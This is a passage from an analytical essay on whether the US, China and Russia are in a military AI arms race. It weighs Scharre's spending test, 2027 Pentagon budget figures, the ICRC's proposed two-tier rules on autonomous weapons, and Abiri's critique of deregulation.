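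Chinese military theorists call this future "intelligentized" warfare, in the usual translation. They say that machines transformed armies first, then computer networks did, and that AI will now transform command, weapons and logistics. Elsa Kania studied their writings for *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She found that some of them expected combat to become too fast for human minds, forcing commanders to leave more decisions to machines.

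Chinese leaders have adopted the practical parts of this theory. The 2017 national AI plan set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and it also gave AI a role in command decisions, military simulation and defence equipment. In his report to the October 2022 Communist Party congress, Xi called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities.

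In their 2022 report to Congress on Chinese military power, American officials described a PLA concept called multi-domain precision warfare. They believe the PLA wants to use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in the network of sensors, command posts and supply lines on which American forces depend, and then strike those points from several directions. If they are right, China is developing military AI specifically to fight the United States. However, their account rests mainly on American readings of Chinese military texts, and it describes what PLA planners would like to do, which may be well beyond what they can do.

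Chinese diplomats put more weight on restraint. In a position paper of December 2021, they urged states, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek "absolute military advantage". The wording recalls the white paper's complaint about the United States. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asks major countries to be prudent and responsible in military uses of AI. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, an obvious objection to American export controls. Chinese officials' opposition to an AI arms race is therefore partly opposition to the American lead. An arms-control white paper of November 2025 restated the case for international governance of military AI.

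Critics contrast these papers with what the PLA buys. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, examines 343 contracts for AI-related equipment that PLA units and state-owned defence firms published in 2020. The contracts include orders for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis software, and simulation and electronic warfare tools. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles. Peter Quaranto writes in an essay for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, a peace studies centre, that at an exercise that year China also showed four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons.

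The purchases do not break any promise, because neither the position paper nor the Initiative commits China to giving up a weapon. Chinese diplomats have said they could support a ban on autonomous weapons, but it would cover very little, because their 2018 definition includes only weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop after launch. China's strict domestic AI laws, which The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) contrasts with American reluctance to regulate, are about content and data, so they do not imply military restraint either. The critics are right only that worry about an arms race has not kept China from buying what it would need to compete in one.

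McGuire thinks that China would be unlikely to keep an agreement on AI safety, partly because leading PLA strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Such texts show what officers read and debate, but they do not commit Xi to anything. McGuire also points to a 2024 meeting on AI risks, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. China's conduct there is better evidence than the strategists' writings, but it was a single meeting, and China could object to chip controls and still want an agreement on other terms.

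Some Chinese officers also favour rules. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at a lecture in Beijing in the summer of 2026 that China and the United States should lead in writing them, as Yang reported in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (2026). His opinion does not commit Xi either.

Contracts are stronger evidence than essays because they cost money, but the published ones omit secret programmes and record only what a unit ordered, not whether it worked. A parade shows that a machine exists, but not how much it can do by itself. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. Official predictions of intelligentized war give a more confident picture of the PLA than its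 own experts do.

### Russia

The best-known sentence about the AI race comes from Vladimir Putin, who told students on 1 September 2017 that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world". People who quote him usually leave out what he said next, that nobody should gain a monopoly and that Russia, if it led, would share its knowledge with the world as it shares its nuclear technology. He also predicted that future wars would be fought between drones, and that a side that lost all its drones would have to surrender.

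This was a forecast, and no military programme came with it. The national AI strategy that Putin approved in 2019 is mostly about research, education and the economy. His later speeches often return to the danger of a foreign monopoly, so he too describes his country as resisting someone else's dominance. Russia has fewer means of resisting, and Mahmood puts it as much as four years behind the United States and China, although the column gives no source for the estimate.

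Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Russian armed forces liked to show off large ground robots. The most famous was the Uran-9, an uncrewed vehicle armed with a cannon and missiles. In 2018, Russian military researchers admitted that it had repeatedly lost contact with its operators and had trouble firing its gun during trials in Syria.

The war in Ukraine shifted Russian money and attention to cheap drones. Russia's defence ministry set up a department for AI in 2022. In 2024 it founded Rubicon, a centre that develops drone tactics and trains crews. By the end of 2025 it had made uncrewed systems a separate branch of the armed forces. Quaranto writes that Russia, with Iranian support, is rapidly increasing its production of long-range attack drones.

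AI entered these programmes largely because of jamming, the problem that Earl Attlee had described to the House of Lords. Designers gave some drones software that keeps tracking a target the pilot has chosen after the radio link fails. Others may search for and select targets themselves. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, did this with an American-designed Nvidia computer.

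Captured hardware is much better evidence of what Russia can build than a speech to students, but it has limits. Ukraine gains from stressing the threat, especially when the parts come from an American company, and a circuit board does not show how well the software recognises a tank or how often Russian crews let it choose targets.

In papers for the UN, Russian diplomats have argued that existing humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and does not need adapting. They add that automated weapons can spare civilians because they can be more accurate than human operators, who make mistakes under stress. Britain's Ministry of Defence takes nearly the same position on existing law, but it also expects adversaries to be less responsible. If the ministry is right about Russia, existing law offers little protection against Russian autonomous weapons, and a new treaty would offer just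 as little against a state determined to ignore it.

### How each side cites the others

A week before the September 2026 summit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that the United States and China each see the other as the problem. Officials in both countries have said this in strategy papers for about ten years.

In November 2014 the Pentagon began its Third Offset Strategy, an attempt to use new technology to make up for growing Chinese and Russian strength. AI and autonomy soon became its core. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, defended that choice in a speech in Washington in December 2015. He said China was investing heavily in robotics, and he quoted Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, as saying that Russia might soon create "a complete roboticized unit" able to conduct operations independently.

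Work was relying on a translated prediction. Russia had no such unit in service, and the Uran-9's failures in Syria suggest that Russia was not close to having one. When Russia created a branch for uncrewed systems about ten years after the speech, it was responding to the war in Ukraine, and humans flew most of the drones.

Chinese strategists studied the American programme, and Kania found that it influenced their ideas about AI and fed a fear that the PLA would fall a technological generation behind. The 2019 white paper expressed the same fear, describing a "growing technological generation gap" and concluding that China had to put more effort into military modernisation. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had published a summary of its first AI strategy, which named Chinese and Russian investment in military AI as a threat to American advantages and a reason to move faster. Trump made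 a similar argument in June 2026 when he complained about competitors' autonomous technologies, though he didn't name a country.

A government can cite a rival's programme to justify one it would have started anyway. The Pentagon might well have invested in autonomy even if Gerasimov had said nothing, because Work was more worried that China and Russia had acquired the kind of accurate long-range missiles that had given American forces their advantage. Officials who need money from a legislature also have an incentive to repeat a rival's most alarming statements. But Chinese planners could not know how much of Work's speech was salesmanship, and they had to plan for the programme he was defending, which was real.

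## The view that there is no arms race to win

Officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow all justify their military AI by pointing to their rivals. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks "arms race" is the wrong term for this competition. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that countries compete to adopt military AI but spend far too little on it to be in one. He still considered the competition dangerous, partly because people who believe they are in a race may cut corners.

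### The spending test

Scharre took his definition of an arms race from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Under this definition, the military spending of two or more countries must grow abnormally fast at the same time. The countries must be roughly equal in capability and base their defence policies largely on each other, and the growth must come from their rivalry rather than domestic causes. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25.

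Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on capability and interdependence, but he thought AI did not meet the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government, a research service, had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget of more than $700 billion. The spending condition concerns growth rather than share, but with a share that small, AI spending would have had to rise about ninefold in one year to push total growth to 10 percent if the rest of the budget grew by 4.5 percent.

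The test measures total military spending, so it could miss a race in one class of weapon, which rivals could build up quickly while their total budgets grew at the usual rate. Scharre's own examples of arms races, in British and German battleships and in American and Soviet nuclear weapons, each involved a single class. Applying the test only to AI spending would make it too easy to meet, because spending on almost any new technology grows by more than 10 percent a year when it starts from very little.

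Scharre preferred to call the situation a security dilemma, and he worried that it could leave everyone worse off in two ways. The first involved speed. Robert Work had asked in 2016 what the United States would do if its competitors adopted "Terminators" that made bad decisions faster than humans could make good ones. Each side might automate more just to keep up, until neither could control how a war escalated or ended. Scharre was willing to call this an "arms race in speed" in the biologists' sense, where predators and prey evolve against each other and neither gains a lasting lead.

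Scharre also worried that, although armed forces want reliable equipment, fear of a rival could persuade them to field AI before testing it properly. Schedule pressure had similarly led managers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft to skip most of the planned tests of one dangerous condition. He therefore advised governments to stop talking about an "AI arms race" and to spend visibly on testing, to show rivals that they took safety seriously.

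Scharre kept to this view in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, describing an "adoption competition". He said the United States and China would have roughly the same AI, with American companies perhaps six to twelve months ahead. But he thought the US military was at least five years behind those companies in using it, so a one-year lead in the laboratory "means nothing". He expected the winner to be whichever armed force best reorganised itself around the technology.

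He also said AI made up about 1 percent of the US defence budget. "That's not even a priority," he added, and named the F-35 fighter as the real priority. He credited the figure to work Bloomberg had done "a couple years ago", so it may just be the 2020 estimate rounded up.

### Other reasons to doubt the race

Scharre also objected that AI is not a weapon. He compared it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and expected its civilian uses to matter more to national power in the long run than its military ones. But countries can still race to build particular weapons that use a general-purpose technology. The steam turbine, for example, drove both power stations and the battleships of the Anglo-German naval race.

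Stefka Schmid of the Technical University of Darmstadt and her co-authors suggest calling the competition a "geopolitical innovation race" instead. *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025) summarises their study of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. They describe an arms race as a contest in which each state acts as a single unit, seeks security, treats the technology as a weapon and expects to gain only what its rival loses. In the strategy papers, however, governments described networks of companies, ministries and universities, and wanted growth and prestige as well as security. They wrote about AI mostly as a key economic technology, although one Chinese document mentioned weapons called "killer bees". They alternated between wanting to beat their rivals and wanting to gain alongside them. PEASEC, Schmid's research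 group at Darmstadt, adds that governments rarely use their opportunities to cooperate.

The government papers that Schmid and her colleagues quote are weak evidence about what armies are buying now. National AI strategies are bound to focus on the economy, and the papers date from 2017 to 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The contrast over gains and losses is also smaller than it looks, because rivals in an arms race can also both gain, as they would from joint restraint in the prisoner's dilemma.

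Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, doubts that China is in the race that Americans describe. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that Chinese leaders had not made a national goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform humans on most cognitive tasks. The leaders mainly wanted to spread existing AI through the economy, they wrote, and showed no sign of funding anything like the Manhattan Project. They described the race to AGI as one between American companies, which cited China when they lobbied against regulation. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, makes a similar case, citing the industry's newspaper advertisements, white papers and testimony to Congress.

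Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race a fiction that is dangerous because it could come true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. In a stag hunt, where each country prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, a mistaken American belief that China was racing could be enough to make both race.

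This argument is about AGI and doesn't carry over easily to military AI. The PLA can buy armed drones and intelligence software whether or not Chinese leaders care about AGI. Chinese planners also had a real American programme to be alarmed about, the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) write that competition in AI has no finish line, unlike the space race, which had one on the Moon. The only lasting way to win, they argue, would be to conquer the rival, wreck its ability to do AI research or threaten it into submission, and politicians who talk about winning rarely say that they mean this. This is a fair reply to Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", but it does not show that there is no arms race, because arms races seldom have finish lines either. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled"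 AI races under way, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China.

Britain's case against a treaty would still hold if all these critics were right. The Ministry of Defence only needs to show that rivals would break a ban and benefit from doing so, which could happen even between states whose military budgets are barely growing.

### What governments plan to spend

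In April 2026, six months after Scharre's interview, the Pentagon asked Congress for much more money for AI and drones. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion under "next generation technology and autonomy," out of a total request of $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027. Much of the money under that heading would go to things other than AI.

| Item | $ billion | What it would pay for |
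|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 46.0 | Computing centres at home and abroad, and portable computing for units in the field |
| Uncrewed systems | 16.9 | Machines for use in the air, on land, on the sea and under it |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 | Interceptors and other protection, including at more than 250 sites |
| Logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites, containers and transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software that lets machines work together |
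| Force generation | 4.3 | Staff, exercises and upkeep |
| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 | Classified |
| AI "pace-setting" projects | 0.5 | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

The three items labelled AI, together with the software for collaborative autonomy, total $53.4 billion, or 3.7 percent of the request. That is about five times the share that Bloomberg Government found in 2020. The comparison is rough, because the older estimate covered research and development, while most of the new money is for computing centres. The table also leaves out any AI in the ordinary budget. The whole heading is 7 percent of the request, but it includes containers and interceptors that may involve no AI.

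Scharre's remark about priorities is also out of date. In the same document, the request for air superiority, which includes the F-35, is $14.4 billion, about a seventh of the request for technology and autonomy. The ordinary budget also funds fighters, so the comparison doesn't prove that drones now come first, but AI is plainly a priority.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), funding for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. ExecutiveGov reported that total spending on drones and counter-drone technology would triple, which is a better guide to what the armed forces would gain. The Pentagon describes its $53.6 billion drone programme as a "multi-year" investment, so the money may not all be spent in 2027.

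Wallace's test concerns total spending. Bloomberg Government put the full defence request at $1.5 trillion, 42 percent above the 2026 budget, which implies a 2026 budget of about $1.06 trillion. Even after inflation, that growth is far above Wallace's 10 percent. But most of the increase is for things other than technology and autonomy, such as missiles, minerals and factories. Without the $102.5 billion for technology and autonomy, the total would still grow by 32 percent. If that $102.5 billion were all new money and the rest of the budget stayed flat, it would raise the total by almost 10 percent, whereas the $5 billion of 2020 could not have raised it by even 1 percent.

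These figures are requests. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon sought $350 billion, including the $102.5 billion, through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Breaking Defense (2026) called relying on this procedure a bet.

Britain's figures are smaller and vaguer. Ministers have promised to spend at least 10 percent on "novel technologies", but they have not always said 10 percent of what. One Ministry of Defence press release refers to the ministry's whole "budget", while Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) refers to the equipment budget. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, gave the most precise version in May 2026, when he told Parliament that the base was the "equipment procurement budget". A tenth of the whole budget planned for 2027-28 would be £7.4 billion, and a tenth of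 the equipment budget would be less.

Pollard called the 10 percent an "ambition" and said that the Ministry of Defence would settle its definition of novel technologies in the Defence Investment Plan. His examples were uncrewed systems, autonomous systems and AI-enabled capabilities, and the press release also mentions laser weapons. The pledge is therefore not a figure for military AI. Under the ministry's *The Defence Investment Plan*, the total budget grows by 27 percent after inflation between 2023-24 and 2029-30, or about 4 percent a year, which Wallace would have considered normal.

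Evidence on China is older and thinner. Fedasiuk and his colleagues at Georgetown estimated from contracts published in 2020 that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment, just under 1 percent of China's official defence budget and close to the American share at the time. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in 2025, faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for an arms race. Russia's total military spending rose by 38 percent in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, but the country was fighting a large war. Reliable figures for Russian spending on military AI are lacking.

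Worldwide estimates are the least useful. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, report that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and is forecast to reach $38.8 billion by 2028. They took the numbers from a February 2025 article for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and do not say which countries or purchases they cover. The 2023 total was less than half a percent of world military spending. The $46 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI infrastructure alone exceeds the worldwide forecast for 2028, so either the two figures count different things or the forecast is already out of date.

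### What budgets miss

Military budgets omit most of the money that pays for AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke estimate investment by the leading AI companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, and armed forces can adapt the resulting models without paying to develop them. Scharre anticipated this objection in 2021, writing that adding private investment would make the total larger but weaken the case for calling the competition an *arms* race, because most of the money does not go into weapons.

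Wallace's answer is less persuasive now. Mishra and colleagues point out that Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their bans on military use, and Hegseth's contracts now require suppliers to permit any lawful use. Chatham House (2026) cites the growth of dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses, as one reason more countries want to develop their own. Still, companies invest mainly to beat other companies. Wallace required military rivalry to cause the growth, so most private investment would fail his test even if the military used every resulting model.

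A race in speed or numbers may also not show up in military budgets. Scharre noted that scholars look for unusual growth in military spending or in military forces, but he tested only spending. Small drones are cheap, so a country can add a great many without increasing its budget by much. A government that relaxes its testing rules to get ahead may even save money. When Hegseth says that "speed wins", as Arbel and Tokson quote him, and lets officials waive requirements, he is racing in a way that would not appear in spending figures. This supports Scharre's warning about haste, but it also means that a small budget does not prove that nobody is racing.

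Scharre wrote in 2021 that spending on military AI was "nowhere near large enough" for an arms race. The 2027 budget request makes that judgment out of date for the United States, and his figure of 1 percent is no longer a sound basis for argument. His conclusion still holds under Wallace's strict definition, though by a narrower margin. The American increase is a single year's request and is mostly for things other than AI. China's official budget is growing at less than 10 percent a year, and Russia's growth is clearly due to the war in Ukraine. If Congress funds increases of this size for several years and China responds in kind, the situation will meet Wallace's definition too.

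## The argument that international rules protect security and industry

Doubts about the arms race do not refute Britain's case against a treaty. Supporters of a treaty agree that Britain has dangerous rivals, but argue that binding rules would make the country safer from them and help its defence firms. Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, made both claims twice in the House of Lords in May 2022.

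### Lord Browne's case

In the *Queen's Speech Debate* of 18 May, Browne pointed to Russia's losses in Ukraine, where soldiers with little training had wrecked Russian tanks with shoulder-fired missiles. He argued that as weapons became smaller, more effective and more widely dispersed, armies could no longer expect to dominate just by having more troops and money. Ukraine was also using face-recognition software to identify dead Russian soldiers, and the same software might one day pick out living ones for a weapon to attack. Without an international ban, Browne said, it was "inevitable" that someone would eventually use autonomous weapons against British citizens or soldiers.

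The Ministry of Defence fears the same thing, but it wants Britain to be free to answer with similar weapons, whereas Browne wanted fewer of them in the world. His tank example partly supports his view, because a country with expensive equipment and a small army has much to lose when cheap weapons spread. But it also supports the ministry's view, because Ukraine, which Britain was helping, was the side that gained from cheap missiles.

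On 25 May Browne repeated that regulation would not mean abandoning the technology's military potential. He said that industry needed guidance on what it could build, and mentioned that German engineering leaders had just asked for clearer law. He also argued that weapons outside human control offer no "genuine or sustainable advantage". He warned about trusting machines, citing the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of more than 900 people who ran local branches. English courts had presumed that the computer was working properly, and Browne wanted the opposite presumption for lethal machines.

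The Post Office case shows that people can trust faulty software for years, but it doesn't show that armies using such software lose battles. If uncontrolled weapons offered no advantage, armies would have little reason to buy them and there would be little need for a treaty. Browne's claim is more convincing as a warning about haste. Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain that engineers can train a targeting model on many landscapes, then test and adjust it in only one, making it worse in the others without noticing. An army might discover this only in a war. A rule requiring predictable weapons would therefore forbid some that would have failed in combat.

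### What a treaty would prohibit and restrict

Most supporters of a ban or regulation now propose a two-tier approach, in which a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and restrict how armed forces use the rest. This is narrower than a demand to give up military AI, although either "ban" or "regulation" can easily sound like one. Browne called for both in the same speeches.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and helps victims of war, has published one of the most detailed versions of this argument. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the usual way, as a weapon that, after a human activates it, attacks when its sensors detect a match for a stored "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. The person who activated it does not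 know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. The definition excludes decision-support systems, weapons that only navigate by themselves, and weapons that lock on to a target chosen in advance.

The first prohibition would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose behavior users cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using one to firing blind. The law already requires commanders to aim at military targets and limit harm to civilians, and a commander who cannot foresee a weapon's effects can do neither.

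The second would cover autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier's legal status is much less stable than a tank's. Soldiers gain protection the moment they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a sensor may miss the change. Someone putting down a rifle can look much like someone about to raise one. Even humans disagree about the signs of surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium regard a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk.

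All other autonomous weapons would be legal within limits. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, warships and missiles. A truck that soldiers have borrowed would not qualify, because a similar truck may be carrying refugees. Users would have to limit a weapon's operating time, area and number of strikes, and keep it away from civilians. Where feasible, a human would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. Otherwise, it would need a reliable way to destroy or disable itself.

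Britain already accepts part of this argument. In 2022 ministers told Parliament that people can control a weapon by setting its operating limits as well as by watching it in real time, and gave missile defence as an example. The British branch of the Stop Killer Robots campaign agrees. The government and the campaign disagree mainly about whether to put such limits into new law, and about weapons that target people.

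### A ship's gun and a drone

The Phalanx, the anti-missile gun on British warships, would pass most of these tests easily. It shoots at missiles, which are military by nature. It protects one ship, operates for short periods and has a crew that can stop it. The ICRC cites such guns to illustrate the limits that armed forces already observe. On the open sea, a captain could use a Phalanx much as before. Near an airport or in a crowded harbour, where civilian aircraft might fly into range, the crew would probably have to turn off the automatic mode and approve each engagement.

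The Kargu, a small Turkish attack drone, would lose more. Browne told the Lords that, according to the UN, an autonomous drone had killed people in Libya in 2020. The UN experts named the Kargu among the weapons used against retreating fighters and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link, but they did not establish that one had killed anyone after choosing its own target.

If an army wanted to use a drone like this against infantry, the ICRC's proposed rules would forbid software that searches for people and attacks them, no matter how accurate it was or how small the area. An operator could still find a soldier on the video feed and fly the drone at him. If jamming then cut the link, the drone could keep following that soldier, because the operator had already chosen the target. With different software, the drone could search for tanks by itself for a limited time in an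 area without civilians, provided that it disabled itself if it found none.

These rules would address much of Earl Attlee's objection about jammed drones. Under heavy jamming, a country could still complete attacks its operators had begun and send drones to hunt for armour, but not for infantry.

This depends, however, on what "unpredictable" means. In one passage, the ICRC is most concerned about weapons whose behaviour can change after an attack begins. Under that definition, an army could use a model that engineers had trained, tested and then frozen. But the ICRC's list of proposed rules says more broadly that weapons which "incorporate machine learning" are likely to be unpredictable. Software that recognises a tank in a camera image normally relies on machine learning, so the tank-hunting drone would probably be illegal under this wording, and most of Attlee's objection would apply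 again. The same wording could also cover a future version of the Phalanx that used machine learning to tell drones from birds.

The ICRC would prohibit weapons designed to target people as well as their use, so the owner of a drone with a switched-off mode for finding people would probably have to remove that software. The Ministry of Defence's complaint that a treaty might outlaw functions nobody uses is fair in this case, although deleting one mode is a much smaller loss than giving up the drone.

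### Protection from rivals and armed groups

Article 36, a British organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons and helps to lead Stop Killer Robots, argues that Britain cannot avoid international norms by refusing to negotiate them. Minor, an adviser to Article 36, wrote in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, given to the Lords committee in April 2023, that norms would develop anyway. Without a treaty, the countries that used autonomous weapons, "including adversaries the UK is concerned about", would set the norms by example. If Russian autonomous drones hunted infantry for years and few governments objected, it would become harder to argue that existing law forbids such attacks.

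This is a good reply to the ministry, which assumes that having no treaty leaves Britain free. Russia would be equally free, and its practice would influence what other countries consider normal. A treaty would at least let Britain help write the standard by which others judge both countries.

But a common rule binds a rival only if the rival joins, and Minor did not expect every rival to join. She predicted that the Geneva talks would produce nothing binding, and wanted willing states to negotiate through the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority. Her prediction has been right so far. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations in Geneva in November 2026 and that the talks will continue until 2028.

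After Labour won the 2024 election, Minor argued in *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons* that standards agreed without the military powers could still "influence all states' calculations and behaviour". She pointed out that Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, all NATO members, had backed a binding instrument. John Healey, the new defence secretary, had promised to lead UN efforts to negotiate arms controls for AI. Yet the Strategic Defence Review of 2025 repeated the expectation that Britain's competitors were "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". UNA-UK, the charity that supplies the British campaign's coordinator, reported that the review was criticised at a meeting in Westminster for not explaining how Britain would make sure it kept to such standards itself.

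The ICRC cites landmines as evidence that a treaty can work without every country joining. The number of victims has fallen greatly since most countries agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. But the ICRC admits that mines have not disappeared, partly because military powers are reluctant to give them up before potential adversaries do. Although the ICRC is a leading supporter of a treaty, this point is very close to the ministry's argument.

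The ICRC concludes that governments should ban a weapon before armies have it. Governments banned lasers designed to blind people in 1995, and the ICRC says that full compliance was possible because nobody had fielded them. An early ban also means that no country has to disarm before its rivals do. The ICRC believes that there is still time to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because armies have so far used autonomous weapons against objects. But governments may have little time left. Ukrainian intelligence already describes a Russian drone that selects its own targets, and a drone that can find a truck would need little new software to find a soldier.

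Armed groups are harder to restrain because they do not sign treaties. A treaty could still limit their supply of weapons if its members stopped making and exporting drones that hunt people. This would help against a group that buys finished weapons, but much less against one that puts freely available software on a shop-bought drone. Some of the attacks that Browne called inevitable could therefore happen even with a ban.

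### What industry would gain

Browne thought that a company could build more confidently if it knew what the law allowed, and Minor likewise wrote that innovators lacked clear guidance. According to the ICRC's paper, governments disagree about what existing humanitarian law requires of autonomous weapons. A company that sells to several armies may therefore face several interpretations of the same law. It may also spend ten years on a product that a later treaty prohibits. Specific rules would reduce both risks in the countries that joined.

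In 2022 British ministers told Parliament that an international instrument "would have to ban undefined systems" and would therefore harm legitimate research. UNA-UK's *UK Stop Killer Robots*, a commentary on their answers, replied that the purpose of negotiating is to define the systems. The ministers' objection is weaker now because experts in Geneva agreed on a description of autonomous weapons in September 2026.

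UNA-UK also accused the government of inconsistency. Ministers wanted a new law for uncrewed ships to "prevent regulatory hurdles becoming a blocker for the pace of innovation", yet claimed that a law on uncrewed weapons would slow innovation. The cases differ somewhat, because much of the law of the sea assumes that a ship has a crew. A new law for uncrewed ships would therefore permit something now legally doubtful, whereas a weapons treaty would mostly forbid things. Still, the comparison shows that ministers don't believe new law always hinders industry.

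Earlier weapons bans still left companies with products to make. According to the ICRC, bans on anti-personnel mines, blinding lasers and exploding bullets did not stop the development of similar weapons for use against vehicles and equipment. Such a distinction would be harder to enforce for software. A mine that needs a vehicle's weight to set it off is physically different from one that a footstep will trigger, but a program that recognises tanks may be nearly identical to one that recognises people, apart from the images its makers trained it on. A company that knew exactly what was banned might still have trouble proving that its product was allowed.

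### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, goes further than the treaty's supporters. He questions whether a country gains security by giving up rules at all, though he does not dispute the race itself. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a state must drop AI safety rules to win a race with rivals, and that it can deal with the risks once it has won. He finds versions of this belief in both Washington and Beijing.

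He argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions are all true.

1. **A durable lead.** A burst of unregulated speed must produce an advantage that rivals cannot quickly erase. Abiri doubts this because the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one, on a public ranking, shrank from 9.3 to 1.7 percent in thirteen months.
2. **A real drag from rules.** Safety rules must slow developers enough to matter in the race. Abiri replies that good rules can speed things up, as when British financial regulators let companies test products under supervision and cut the time to approval by 40 percent.
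3. **A net security gain.** The safety that comes from being first must outweigh the new dangers from systems released in haste. Abiri thinks the dangers are greater, and lists cyberattacks, disinformation, help with biological weapons and, eventually, AI that nobody controls.

Abiri calls the second assumption "Low Drag", a confusing name because people who hold it believe that the drag from rules is high. He concedes that bad rules slow companies down, citing an American banking law that raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. He also concedes that a single year's lead might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits. A temporary lead could then be enough if it were large, so much depends on the third assumption.

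If Abiri is right about that one, the contest may not be a prisoner's dilemma. In the version described earlier, a state gets one point more by racing than by restraint, whatever its rival does. Suppose a racing state loses 1.5 points to accidents, leaks or loss of control in its own untested systems. Racing is then worth 2.5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 0.5 instead of 2 if the rival races. Restraint is still worth 3 and 1, so it is now better in both cases, and the state should keep its safety rules without waiting for a treaty.

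This argument works only for harm that a state does to itself. If an American model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, every country is in danger, including those with strict rules. A state that regulates alone is still exposed to its rival's carelessness. Harm of this kind is a reason to want an agreement, but it gives a state much less reason to regulate first. The dangers Abiri describes include both kinds of harm, and he does not separate them.

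He also writes about AI in general, and mostly about companies that develop large models. His first assumption fits the British debate badly. The Ministry of Defence can oppose a treaty without expecting a lasting lead, because it also fears lacking a weapon that an enemy has. In a war, a six-month advantage may be enough. Drones also depend on factories and trained crews, which spread more slowly than software.

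The second assumption applies only partly to weapons. A testing requirement may slow a weapons developer or save it from mistakes, much as it would a bank or a drug company. But a prohibition takes the weapon away, and a better approval process cannot make up for that. Abiri's evidence is therefore relevant to the restrictions in a two-tier treaty but hardly to its bans.

The third argument applies best to military AI, though the dangers are different. They include weapons that fail in unfamiliar places, automated systems that escalate a crisis, and cheap copies in the hands of an enemy. Abiri's criticism also applies more closely to Pete Hegseth's orders to the Pentagon than to Britain's refusal to sign a treaty. Hegseth put speed ahead of testing, which is an almost pure example of the Regulation Sacrifice.

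### How much the rules would restrain

The promise that useful weapons will stay legal makes a treaty easier for armed forces to accept, but it may also leave the treaty with little effect. The ICRC said in *Autonomous weapons*, a summary of its original recommendations, that it understood its proposals to be in line with current military practice. If so, few armies would have to change much when the treaty took effect.

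The treaty would also not cover decision-support systems, even where a human had only seconds to approve each target. According to UNA-UK, all the panellists at the Westminster meeting agreed that a few seconds are not enough for meaningful control. Yet under the ICRC's definition, the rules don't apply to a weapon if a human picks the target, so an army might comply just by having an operator press a button to approve each one.

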